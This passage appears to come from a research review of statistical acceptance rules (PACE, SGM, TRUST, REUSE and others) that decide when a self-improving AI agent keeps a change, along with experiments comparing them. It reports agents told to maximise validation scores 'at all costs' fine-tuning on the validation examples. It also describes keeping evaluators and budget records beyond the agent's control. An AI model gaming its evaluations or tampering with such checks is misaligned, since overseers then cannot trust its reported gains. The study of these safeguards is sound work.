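The new prompt that beat the old one by 26 to 24 succeeded on six of the 10 tasks where their results differed, and the old prompt succeeded on the other four. Both prompts succeeded or both failed on the remaining 30 tasks, so those tasks provide no evidence about which prompt is better.

A paired test uses only the 10 tasks on which the two versions had different results, and calculates how often a fair coin would produce at least as many heads as one version had wins. For six wins the probability is again 38%, so the result is weak evidence. Nine wins would be stronger evidence, because a fair coin lands heads nine or more times in 10 tosses only 1% of the time. Pairing also removes the effect of an easy or hard set of tasks, because both versions attempt the same ones.

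An ordinary paired test is valid only if the developer fixes the number of tasks in advance. A developer who recalculates the p-value after every task, and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, has many more chances to mistake luck for improvement. But a number fixed in advance may be too small to detect modest gains, or so large that the developer wastes money on candidates whose merits are obvious after a dozen tasks.

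### PACE: a bet on each candidate

PACE, the test that ZayxShawn proposes in place of the greedy rule, lets the agent stop testing at any point. It treats the comparison as a betting game that starts with a wealth of 1. Each time the two versions get different results, PACE bets half of the current wealth on the candidate. A win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

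| Results on tasks that differ | Wealth | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 wins, no losses | 17.1 | Continue |
| 8 wins, no losses | 25.6 | Accept |
| 9 wins, 1 loss | 19.2 | Continue |
| 10 wins, 1 loss | 28.8 | Accept |
| 6 wins, 4 losses | 0.7 | Reject if no tasks remain |

In the rows with one loss, the loss comes among the first eight results, because PACE would otherwise have accepted the candidate after eight straight wins.

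The threshold of 20 comes from the 5% error limit, since 1/0.05 = 20. If the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, the game is fair, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. The gambler's average wealth therefore stays at 1, however long the game lasts. If the wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, a gambler who always stopped there would leave with an average of more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game. If the candidate is worse, the game is unfavourable and the chance of reaching 20 is smaller still. This result, Ville's inequality, holds throughout the game, so checking after each task doesn't push the error rate above 5%. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

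On small validation sets, PACE can reject a very good change. If the two versions get different results on only seven tasks, the candidate can't pass, even if it wins all seven.

The fixed bet also makes some real gains hard to confirm. When each bet is half the wealth, the wealth tends to grow over a long series only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the tasks where the results differ. A prompt that wins 60% of them is better, but its wealth will usually shrink over time. Smaller bets would work better for this prompt, but they would take longer to confirm a large gain. ZayxShawn accepts that PACE is the wrong choice when the likely gains are tiny and missing one does more harm than keeping a useless change.

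The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run. If a proposer offers 30 useless changes, PACE will accept at most 1.5 of them on average, compared with about 11 under the greedy rule. That rate may be low enough for most purposes.

Reusing tasks leaves a larger gap in the guarantee. The fair-game argument assumes that a useless candidate is no more likely to win than to lose on each task where the results differ, but a prompt written to fit the reused tasks breaks this assumption. ZayxShawn treats the effect of reuse as "an empirical matter", which is reasonable for experiments but leaves the 5% figure unproved for an agent that keeps using the same 40 tasks.

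### SGM: one error budget for a whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of making even one false acceptance during a run. Their framework, SGM, treats this chance as a budget, δ, and divides it among the tests. One way to do so gives test number k the level

α(k) = δ / [k(k + 1)].

With an error budget of 5%, the first test uses a significance level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The levels never add up to more than 5%, however many tests are run. The chance of at least one false acceptance is no greater than this sum, so it is also at most 5%.

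The procedure for each candidate is as follows:

1. Screen the candidate on development tasks, which the proposer is free to study. This step doesn't use any of the budget.
2. If the candidate looks promising, fix everything about the comparison: both versions, the scoring rule, the test and the rule for when to stop.
3. Set aside α(k) before seeing any results.
4. Gather fresh paired results and accept the candidate only if they pass the test at that level.
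5. Record the amount as spent, even if the candidate fails or the program crashes.

The last step stops an agent from restarting the program to get its budget back. Wu and colleagues also require the evaluator, access to data and the budget record to be outside the agent's control. An agent that changes any of these needs a new argument that its tests are valid.

SGM can use several kinds of test, including a betting game like the one in PACE. For the betting game, the threshold is 1/α(k), which is 40 for the first test and 2,200 for the tenth. With bets of half the wealth, the candidate would need 10 straight wins in the first test and 19 in the tenth. Wu and colleagues also spread the initial wealth over several bet sizes, so that the test doesn't depend on a single guess about the size of the gain.

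The guarantee requires fresh results, meaning results from a random draw made after the developer has fixed the candidate. The draw can be of new tasks or from a fixed pool, even if some tasks come up again, but with a fixed pool the guarantee covers only performance on that pool. For example, SGM could draw from the same 40 tasks thousands of times and correctly establish that a new prompt that solves 26 of them beats an old one that solves 24, but this wouldn't show that the new prompt is better on any other task.

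Wu and colleagues demonstrated SGM on an image classifier, using a pool of about 50,000 images. The second candidate had gained 0.4 points on development images, but in 25,000 new draws it beat the incumbent 401 times and lost 405 times, so SGM kept the incumbent.

The shrinking significance levels make later improvements harder to accept. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting a change that wins 55% of comparisons, if each test can use at most 512 tasks on which the old and new versions get different results. A betting test at the 5% level accepts the change 29% of the time. At the level for the tenth test, it does so 4.6% of the time, and no test with the same limits could exceed 14.6%. They also prove that if every test has a fixed maximum number of such comparisons, the agent will accept only a finite number of changes, even if it runs forever and good candidates keep coming.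 The proof doesn't give a useful estimate of when the agent would stop accepting changes, but a developer can delay that point by allowing more tasks for later tests.

### Keeping a record of each decision

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on SGM in a larger system called SEA. In each round, SEA produces a certificate, which records the decision, the measurements behind it and the error budget spent, but doesn't prove that a change was good. The certificates form a ledger that an auditor can read after the run.

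SEA's version of the SGM rule runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and calculates a cautious lower bound on the gain. It accepts the candidate if

lower bound − s × W ≥ −tolerance.

W measures how differently the two versions' scores are distributed, and s is the system's assumed sensitivity to changes in the agent. The correction accounts for the possibility that changing an agent also alters the work it does later. For example, a coding agent that starts making larger edits will face different errors from those in its old records. As in SGM, the error level shrinks from one test to the next. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system returns "no solution found" and keeps the incumbent, and it could do so indefinitely.

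The correction works only if someone knows a sound value for s. Sengupta doesn't claim to have proved that the combined system is safe. Each statistical component has a published guarantee, but those guarantees weren't designed for an agent that creates its own candidates and changes its own future data. Sengupta also left this gate out of the live software-repair runs because it took too long, so the improvements in those runs aren't evidence that the gate works.

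### TRUST: limiting the share of bad changes

A developer may not mind one bad change among 20 good ones. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, argue that a limit on making any false acceptance at all can block too many useful changes. Their rule, TRUST, limits the proportion of accepted changes that are bad. They call this the false evolution rate:

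FER = E[bad changes accepted / all changes accepted],

where E averages over possible runs, and the ratio counts as zero if the agent accepts nothing. TRUST keeps this rate at or below a chosen limit, q. Because q limits an average, a single run can exceed it.

A change counts as bad only if it lowers true performance by at least a set tolerance, ε. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues set q to 30% and ε to 10 percentage points, which makes the formal guarantee quite loose. On average, up to 30% of the accepted changes could each lower performance by 10 points or more, and the others could each lower it by up to just under 10. Several small losses in a row could add up to a large one, a problem that researchers who study updates to medical software call bio-creep. In the experiments, non-improving changes made up under 3% of acceptances on average, a far better result than the guarantee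 ensures.

TRUST also uses a betting test, but it sets the level differently from SGM:

level = budget for this round × (1 + number of changes accepted so far).

Suppose q is 30% and TRUST divides it equally over 30 rounds, so each round gets 1%. Before any acceptance, the level is 1% and the wealth has to reach 100. After two acceptances, the level is 3% and the threshold falls to about 33. TRUST can use a less demanding test as acceptances accumulate because one bad change makes up a smaller share of a longer list, whereas SGM becomes stricter over the same rounds.

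Rounds can get different shares of the budget. A language model reads the candidate and the history of the run, and can assign more of the budget to a change that looks promising, but it has to do this before validation starts. A poor judgement wastes some of the budget but can't raise the total above q.

The tolerance affects how the bets pay out. TRUST gives the candidate 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Call this result Y. After each task, it multiplies the wealth by

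1 + η × (Y − u)/u,

where η is the fraction of the wealth at stake and u is the average result at which a change would just count as bad. With a tolerance of 10 points, u is 0.45. A tie scores more than that, so it counts slightly in the candidate's favour. This makes sense because TRUST is testing whether the candidate avoids a large loss, and a tie is some evidence that it does.

With half the wealth at stake each time, the running example's six wins, four losses and 30 ties would leave a wealth of about 5.5 under TRUST, compared with 0.7 under PACE. That is still well short of 100, but an edit that changed nothing would pass after 86 ties in a row. Some useless text is therefore likely to accumulate in the prompt under TRUST.

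TRUST corrects for reused tasks by raising u. If ζ is the chance that the next task has already appeared in an earlier validation, then

u = (1 − ε)/2 + ζβ,

where β is a correction the developer chooses. Gao and colleagues used 0.01, which raises u from 0.45 to 0.46 when every task is a repeat.

Their proof assumes this correction is large enough, meaning that a bad candidate's expected result on a repeated task exceeds 0.45 by at most β, whatever happened earlier in the run. A β of 0.01 corresponds to a bias of two percentage points in the difference between the scores. That might be realistic if the proposer sees only a general summary of past errors. But if it reads the failed tasks and writes instructions for them, the bias on those tasks could be much larger, and the limit on the false evolution rate would no longer hold. Gao and colleagues don't offer a way to set β from data, so the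 developer has to guess how much reuse helps a bad change.

### REUSE: showing the proposer only the decision

Sun and colleagues' rule, REUSE, keeps a fixed validation set for the whole run and restricts what the proposer can learn from it. The proposer can study any amount of development data, but after each validation it learns only whether the rule accepted a candidate and which one, not the scores, answers or individual results.

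Even these decisions reveal something about the validation tasks. If the rule accepts an instruction about dates, the proposer may guess that dates matter and write more instructions of the same kind. But it can learn only a limited amount, and the possibilities can be counted.

With one candidate per round, the first two rounds can end in only four ways: reject and reject, reject and accept, accept and reject, or accept and accept. For each of these histories, the proposer's data and random choices determine which candidate it will offer in round three. So there are at most four possible candidates for that round, and one could list them without looking at the validation tasks. A paired test of any candidate on the list is valid as usual. REUSE reserves part of the error budget for every comparison on the list, including those that never take place, so the guarantee holds whichever history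 occurs.

In round t, after p acceptances, each candidate gets

δ(t, p) = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)].

Here α is the budget for the run, K is the number of candidates per round, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in an acceptance. The factor t(t + 1) corrects for repeated testing, as in SGM. C(t − 1, p) and p of the factors of K account for the possible histories, since each acceptance could have been any of K candidates. The last factor of K corrects for selection within the current round, and (p + 1)(p + 2) divides the budget among the possible numbers of acceptances. The amounts for all comparisons that could arise sum to at most α.

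REUSE uses part of each amount for a paired test and the rest for a lower bound on the size of the gain. The lower bounds for accepted changes add up to a guaranteed minimum improvement over the original agent. The developer can inspect this total, but the proposer can't.

With a budget of 5%, one candidate per round and half of each amount spent on the test, the first round has a test level of

0.05 / (2 × 2 × 1 × 1) / 2 = 0.00625.

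The chance of seven heads in a row is 0.0078, which is too high, and the chance of eight is 0.0039. A candidate that never loses therefore needs eight wins. In round 10, after two acceptances, there are 36 ways to place the acceptances among the nine earlier rounds, and the level is

0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 1) / 2 ≈ 0.00000053.

This requires 21 straight wins. The table shows how the requirement depends on the history and on the number of candidates.

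| Stage of the run | Straight wins needed, 1 candidate per round | Straight wins needed, 8 per round |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Round 10, nothing accepted so far | 14 | 17 |
| Round 10, two changes accepted | 21 | 30 |

Acceptances raise the requirement more than rejections do. There is only one way to reject everything in nine rounds, so a long run of rejections gives the proposer very little information. A developer can also avoid the higher requirement that comes with offering eight candidates by choosing the best one on development data and submitting only that.

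These requirements rule out a set of 40 tasks for any but the shortest run. The old prompt solves 24 of the 40, so even a perfect replacement could win only 16. That would be enough in round 1 but not in round 10 after two acceptances. Sun and colleagues used validation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. They also estimate the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect:

smallest gain ≈ √(2d × ln(2/δ(t, p)) / n),

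where d is the share of tasks on which the versions differ and n is the number of validation tasks. For a five-point gain, with the versions differing on a quarter of the tasks, this gives about 1,000 tasks in round 1 and 2,900 in round 10 after two acceptances. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of rules that accept a change when its score passes a threshold, a similar rise in the threshold is unavoidable. Otherwise a proposer could eventually use the pattern of past decisions to get a useless change accepted.

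*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) extends this approach by replacing the validation set after a fixed number of acceptances. This limits the number of possible histories that the budget has to cover. With at most three acceptances in 30 rounds, for example, there are fewer than 31³, or about 30,000. The developer needs new tasks only occasionally instead of in every round.

Of these rules, REUSE has the strongest guarantee for an agent that keeps using the same tasks, but it depends on keeping the validation tasks strictly secret. They must be independent of everything that shaped the proposer, including the development data. A public benchmark may fail this condition from the start if the proposer's model was trained on it. A person can also break the condition accidentally by reading the validation scores halfway through a run and adjusting the proposer's instructions, which gives the proposer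 information that the list of histories doesn't cover.

### Gains on failures, changes on successes

All the rules so far test average performance. A new prompt can pass them if the agent solves 10 more arithmetic tasks but five fewer translation tasks. Hamm and Zhang show that no test of the average alone can prevent performance from dropping on a particular kind of task.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, describe a rule that looks separately at the tasks the incumbent fails and the tasks it already solves. They call it "Two-Gate validation", but it isn't the Two-Gate rule of Wang, Dorchen and Jin. It doesn't limit capacity, and both of its bounds concern changes in performance:

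- The gain on failed tasks must be at least τ. This is the average gain on those tasks multiplied by their share of all tasks, so it measures how much they add to overall performance.
- The average size of the change on previously successful tasks must be at most δ. This δ isn't an error budget. It counts rises and falls alike, so a rise on one task doesn't cancel a fall on another.

The rule also requires the gain to outweigh the worst loss that the second bound allows, after subtracting measurement error:

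τ − e₁ − (1 − Z + e₂)(δ + e₃) > 0.

Z is the share of tasks the incumbent fails, and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the possible errors in measuring the gain, Z, and the change on successful tasks, respectively.

For example, suppose the old prompt fails 40% of its tasks, τ is five points, δ is two points, and each measurement error is at most one point. If every change on the successful tasks were a loss, the losses would total at most 0.61 × 3, or about 1.8 points. Subtracting those losses and one more point of error from the required five points leaves a guaranteed gain of about 2.2 points. To reach five points overall, the new prompt has to improve the failed tasks by an average of 12.5 points.

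The true gain from an accepted change is at least the calculated margin, with a chosen probability. If the total chance of error across all rounds stays within a set limit, the guaranteed gains add up over the run. The developer needs to collect new reference data after every acceptance, because the new incumbent solves and fails different tasks than the old one did.

The rule becomes less useful as the agent improves. An agent that fails only 5% of its tasks has little left to gain, and a two-point limit on changes to the tasks it already passes could still allow a loss of 1.9 points. Measurement error adds another three points, so the rule can't confirm progress beyond a score of about 95%. Cai and colleagues suggest measuring each candidate's actual losses on the tasks the agent already passes instead of assuming the worst, which lets the agent improve further.

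The second bound is an average over all successful tasks, so it can still miss a serious loss in a small category. It also compares each candidate only with the current version, so small losses can add up over successive changes. Hamm and Zhang prove that checking every category separately does not prevent this if the reference is still the current version. With a tolerance of five points, six accepted changes could take 30 points from one category. Hamm and Zhang recommend comparing each category with its original level or with the best level it has reached.

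### What each rule guarantees and assumes

Each of these rules needs validation tasks that resemble the agent's future work and a scorer that grades them correctly. Checking the scorer can itself take a lot of evidence. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* calculates that showing a scorer wrongly passes at most 5% of failed tasks takes about 59 separate tasks that the agent has truly failed, with the scorer catching every failure. A scorer that wrongly passed 5% of failed tasks would catch all 59 only about 5% of the time. Repeating the same task doesn't help much, because the scorer tends to repeat its mistakes. In one test, an AI judge's four false passes all came from a single task.

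| Rule | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | For each useless candidate, the chance of acceptance is at most the chosen level | The proposer didn't fit the candidate to the tasks that test it |
| SGM | The chance of accepting any useless change during the run is at most the budget | Each test uses fresh random draws, and the agent can't alter the tests or the budget record |
| Sengupta's gate | None proved for the complete system | The developer knows how strongly a change to the agent affects its later work |
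| TRUST | The average share of accepted changes that cost at least ε is at most q | Reusing tasks helps a bad candidate by no more than the chosen correction |
| REUSE | The chance of accepting any useless change during the run is at most the budget, even with the same tasks throughout | The validation tasks are independent of the proposer, which learns only the decisions |
| Cai and colleagues' rule | With a chosen probability, every accepted change gains at least its calculated margin | The error limits are valid, and the developer collects new reference data after each acceptance |

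## How often loose and strict rules err

A guarantee limits a rule's errors in the worst case, but it doesn't show how many useless changes the rule accepts from an ordinary proposer or how much progress the rule prevents. Three studies measured this by running the greedy rule and several stricter ones in the same loop, then scoring the results on test tasks that none of the rules used.

### One real gain among useless edits

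ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models solving school arithmetic problems. Every round reused the same 40 validation tasks. ZayxShawn added a harmful instruction to the starting prompt so that removing it would greatly improve accuracy. The proposer's other edits were mostly noise. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Model size | Rule | Accepted per run | False acceptances | Harmful acceptances | Gain in accuracy |
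|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion parameters | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 points |
| 3 billion parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |

PACE accepted only the real improvement. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did equally well, so the benefit here came from requiring evidence, not from the betting game. By stopping early, PACE used about 18% fewer validation runs than the greedy rule.

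The greedy rule's false acceptances made no difference to the smaller model's final accuracy. On the larger model, PACE's 20-point lead is within the noise of five runs, because the greedy results had a standard deviation of 30 points, compared with 4 for PACE. ZayxShawn therefore claims that PACE is more reliable, not that its average accuracy is higher. With the milder harmful instruction described earlier, the greedy rule finished four points ahead.

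### When there is nothing to find

ZayxShawn also ran the models without a planted weakness, at a setting that makes their answers vary between attempts. No large improvement was available, but over three runs per model, the greedy rule accepted an average of 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them didn't raise test accuracy. PACE accepted one edit in three runs on each of the two smaller models and none on the largest.

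These edits lowered the score of the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, by 4.9 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points on average, but its results varied too much between runs to establish a real loss. The largest model ended where it began, and none of its roughly 40 accepted edits had raised its test score, so nearly all of them must have been neutral.

Some edits in the false column may have been small improvements. A one-point gain is about one task in 120, so it can easily fail to show up in the test score. ZayxShawn also turned off random variation in the answers for the test, so an edit that helped only when answers varied would count as false.

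Variation in the agent's answers probably caused much of the churn, because it gives useless edits another chance to be accepted in every round. When the answers were steady and the agent had no planted weakness, both rules accepted almost nothing on the same arithmetic problems.

### Two hundred rounds on one validation set

Sun and colleagues ran a much longer comparison, though on a simpler system. The task was to predict whether a particular type of forest covers a patch of land, using elevation, soil type and similar data. In each of 200 rounds, the model Qwen2.5-7B proposed up to eight changes to the settings of a conventional classifier. They tested each rule in 30 runs and measured true gains on 50,000 separate examples, so their count of false acceptances is far more precise than ZayxShawn's.

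The table shows the results with 2,000 validation examples. The last column is the final gain on those examples minus the true gain.

| Rule | Accepted per run | False acceptances, all runs | True final gain, points | Overstatement, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 13.0 | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| SICA-style | 12.3 | 72 of 370 | 6.36 | 0.34 |
| DGM-style archive | 6.4 | 34 of 193 | 3.89 | 0.06 |
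| Archive, edits one of the best four | 14.3 | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| PACE-style | 6.4 | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| SGM-style, equal budget per test | 1.3 | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

Nearly a fifth of the changes the greedy rule accepted brought no true gain, yet its final result differed from REUSE's by only 0.02 points (standard error 0.25). Its errors were mostly small compared with its successes. The worst accepted change lowered performance by 0.89 points, while the whole run gained seven.

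When validation data were scarce, the SGM-style rule made no false acceptances but was so strict that it missed two-thirds of the available gain. It divided a 5% error budget equally among 1,600 possible tests, so each candidate had to pass at a significance level of about 0.003%. With 10,000 validation examples, the same rule reached 6.90 points, still without a false acceptance. The PACE-style rule had the highest average with that much data, 7.23 points, with three false acceptances out of 243. REUSE and the greedy rule both averaged 7.19.

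The weak result for the DGM-style archive is little evidence of how well archives work for coding agents. This search covered about ten settings of a classifier, where a change that hurts at first probably seldom leads to a better one, so rounds used on weaker versions were likely wasted.

REUSE's result also reflects a different way of searching. It improved drafts on 20,000 development examples and sent only promising ones to validation, while the other rules checked every round's candidates on the validation set. Four REUSE runs gained 9.7 to 10.8 points, while no run under any other rule gained more than 7.44. Without those four, REUSE's average would have been about 6.5, below the greedy rule's. When Sun and colleagues removed the drafts and had REUSE validate one candidate each round, it accepted only 30 changes across 30 runs.

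They also tried removing the validation test while keeping the drafts. They weakened the first screen by using only 500 development examples, so that more poor candidates would get through. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no gain and accepted 47 that did. Without the test, the system accepted six useless or harmful changes, but its final gain wasn't significantly different.

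### Three benchmarks and two larger models

Gao and colleagues compared the rules on language-model agents, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, DROP (questions about a passage, often requiring arithmetic) and APPS (programming problems). Each combination had five runs of 30 rounds. In each round, a rule could use up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200, and the researchers measured the results on 300 test tasks.

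The table averages the six combinations. The largest drop is the biggest fall in test score from any earlier point in the run.

| Rule | Acceptances that were false | Improvements accepted | Final gain, points | Largest drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 | 4.96 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 | 0.01 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 | 0 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
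| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 | 0.05 |

TRUST accepted about one in seven of the improvements it was offered and still had the highest average gain. This was possible because the starting harness contained deliberate weaknesses, such as an instruction on HotpotQA to answer with the first title shown and ignore everything else. Repairing a few of these brought most of the gain, so a rule could miss many smaller improvements and lose little. A strict rule would do worse on a task where progress comes from many small steps.

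TRUST's lead over the greedy rule is only 1.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. The individual results are mixed:

| Benchmark | Model | Greedy gain, points | PACE gain, points | TRUST gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek | 7.9 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | 20.7 | 26.4 | 27.7 |
| DROP | DeepSeek | 36.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 |
| DROP | Qwen | 15.2 | 13.2 | 17.2 |
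| APPS | DeepSeek | 33.9 | 28.7 | 34.6 |
| APPS | Qwen | 28.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 |

The greedy rule beat TRUST on DROP with DeepSeek and on APPS with Qwen, and it beat PACE in four of the six cases. Its lead on APPS with Qwen was small but consistent between runs. The evidence for TRUST is clearest on HotpotQA, where it led with both models by more than chance would readily explain.

SGM accepted no changes in 30 runs with the Bernstein test and three with the Hoeffding test, even though Gao and colleagues had given it a generous error budget of 50%. Forty tasks are far too few for tests of this kind. Under the usual form of Hoeffding's inequality, a candidate would have to beat the incumbent by about 32 points on those tasks in round 1, and by about 47 in round 10. SGM's designers had demonstrated it with 25,000 draws for a single comparison. The result therefore rules out SGM only for small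 validation sets.

TRUST is also sensitive to a setting, the loss it tolerates. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, it accepted no changes with a tolerance of zero and gained only 4.9 points with a tolerance of five points. At ten points, the setting in the main comparison, it gained 11.6. At 15 points it gained the same amount, but 58% of its acceptances were false and the largest drop rose to 5.3 points, about as bad as under the greedy rule. A developer who sets the tolerance too low or too high could lose most of TRUST's advantage.

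### Losses along the way

Defenders of stricter rules argue that the greedy rule's errors matter even if it finishes at about the same level, because people may be using the agent during the run. Under the greedy rule, the agent's test score fell by an average of five points at some stage, and by 8.5 points on APPS with DeepSeek. The drop averaged 0.05 points under TRUST.

One APPS run shows how such a loss happens. The incumbent was instructed to stop after writing its first complete program. In round 17, the proposer changed the instruction so that it would stop once the program seemed to pass the problem's first example. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same, so the greedy rule accepted the change. If each of the six scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least four would have risen 34% of the time.

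On the 300 test problems, the average share of test cases passed fell from 75% to 67%. One problem is to find the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a Martian year of a given length. Its first example is a year of exactly two weeks. The agent's new program handled only whole weeks, which is enough for that example, and failed four of the five test cases.

The average greedy run on APPS with DeepSeek still finished within a point of TRUST, so later changes must have made up for most such losses. These drops matter much less to a developer who runs the search offline and releases only the final version. Stopping early is riskier under the greedy rule, because the run may end just after a bad change.

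Strict rules may also make the final result more predictable, though the evidence conflicts. Final gains varied more under the greedy rule than under TRUST in five of Gao and colleagues' six combinations, and far more than under PACE on ZayxShawn's largest model. In the forest experiment, however, gains varied more under the strict rule, REUSE. With 2,000 validation examples, greedy runs gained between 5.5 and 7.4 points, and REUSE runs between 4.8 and 10.8. REUSE accepted only about three changes per run, so the result depended heavily on which changes those were.

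Each of the three papers introduces one of the rules it compares, and sometimes only approximates the rival rules. For example, Sun and colleagues' PACE-style rule uses a fixed number of tasks instead of a betting game, and it tests eight candidates per round at the full 5% level, whereas PACE tests one. ZayxShawn's models have at most 3 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues' results rest on five runs per combination. A stronger proposer might offer fewer useless changes, which would favor the greedy rule, or fit the validation tasks better, which would favor the strict ones.

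### Do reused benchmarks mislead as much as theory allows?

In theory, a proposer that keeps learning from the same validation set can push its score far above its true performance. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, however, the greedy rule overstated a seven-point gain by less than half a point after 200 rounds with full access to the scores, or by 0.15 points with 10,000 examples.

Their PACE-style rule also made far fewer false acceptances than it would in the worst case, with a total of four across the 30 runs with 2,000 examples. If every round brought eight independent candidates exactly as good as the incumbent, at least one would pass a 5% test in about 67 of the 200 rounds. Most candidates were probably clearly worse than the incumbent, and such candidates rarely pass even a loose test.

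*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports similarly little overfitting in a more demanding setting. Over up to several hundred rounds, agents running on Claude Opus rewrote training code for eight tasks, including recognising images and predicting text. The agents saw their validation scores but not the validation examples. On all eight tasks, the validation scores stayed close to the scores on separate test data.

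This fits earlier evidence that Bertran and colleagues review. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Scores fell, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues found little serious overfitting in more than a hundred machine-learning competitions. However, a 2025 study of automatic tuning by Lennart Schneider and colleagues found that overfitting to validation data was common. It was usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the default settings would have done better.

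Bertran and colleagues' explanation is that good strategies are short. An agent may see hundreds of scores, but its final method is often a brief list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule. Such a short list can't encode much about the quirks of the validation data. To test this, they had a model compress each strategy into 32 tokens and gave the result to a fresh agent that had the training data but not the validation set. For 38 of 41 strategies, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original validation score or beat it. When given an empty prompt, the fresh agent only matched the original agent's first attempt.

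They also tried telling the searching agent only whether each new model beat the best so far. The agent did as well as it did with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. REUSE withholds scores in much the same way, and this result suggests that doing so needn't slow the search.

The same restriction gives a guarantee. If the feedback can lead to at most M different models, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between validation and true accuracy is no more than

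√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

for all of them, where n is the number of validation examples. By the seventh improvement in 50 attempts, the feedback could have taken about 14 million forms. With 5,000 examples and a 5% error limit shared among seven improvements, the gap is at most 4.7 points. With 40 examples the limit is about 53 points, which is no protection at all.

Every validation set in Bertran and colleagues' main experiment had at least 5,000 examples, so their reassuring results don't extend to the small validation sets that many agents use. Their datasets are also public, and Claude may have seen parts of them in training, which could help explain the results. The researchers argue against this explanation because the agents needed many rounds to improve, but they don't rule it out.

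An agent's score on a small set of tasks can rise while its performance on other tasks falls. Gao and colleagues used the same 20 HotpotQA tasks both to propose changes and to decide which to keep, under the greedy rule. The average score on those tasks rose by 24.4 points. The score on 100 test tasks peaked at 5.1 points above its starting value after the first round, then fell to 2.2 points below it.

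One accepted change stored a note with the correct answer to a question about a Lady Gaga album, so the agent got that question right the next time. But the agent also retrieved the note for a test question about a South Korean group, because both questions contained the word "album". As a result, it saw fewer passages and missed one it needed as evidence. Across the test set, the change made 13 answers worse and none better. Because the proposer had seen the answers, this is a much harsher test than reusing tasks available only to the acceptance rule.

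A large validation set doesn't help either if the agent can train on it. In a separate experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score "at all costs". For several tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels to increase the benefit of memorising the examples. Agents fine-tuned their models on the validation examples or added those examples to the training data. Of 102 successive best models, 38 scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on the test data.

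The compression method exposed the overfitted models. A fresh agent working from descriptions of up to 128 tokens could not reproduce the validation score of any of the 38 overfitted models, but it failed on only six of the other 64.

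## Whether accepted gains carry over to new tasks

A validation score is evidence about tasks like those in the validation set, but people want an agent to do better on tasks that nobody has collected yet. Those tasks may come from a different benchmark, and the agent may later run on a different model or with other parts of its harness changed. A change that helps in one of these settings may fail in another. Even on new tasks from the same benchmark, a change that raises the validation score may not help, as happened with RSEA on customer service.

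### A better harness or more attempts?

A system that revises its harness over several rounds also attempts each task several times, and some tasks will succeed on a later attempt by luck. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, measured how much of the reported gains comes from these extra attempts. (They are a different team from those behind Voyager, HGM and the capacity theorem.) They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, with three models and five attempts per task for each of four methods:

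- Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts with the original harness and keeps one.
- Sequential refinement also uses the original harness, but each attempt builds on a summary of the previous one.
- Harness evolution revises a single harness for all the tasks after each round.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task.

The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved. In the right-hand column, the methods could use each task's unit tests as feedback and to choose the final answer or harness.

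| Method | Without unit tests | With unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 |

Without tests, evolving the harness did slightly worse than leaving it alone. GPT-5.4 fell the most, from 75.3% to 69.7%. As with self-written tests, the agent had only its own judgment of which attempts had worked.

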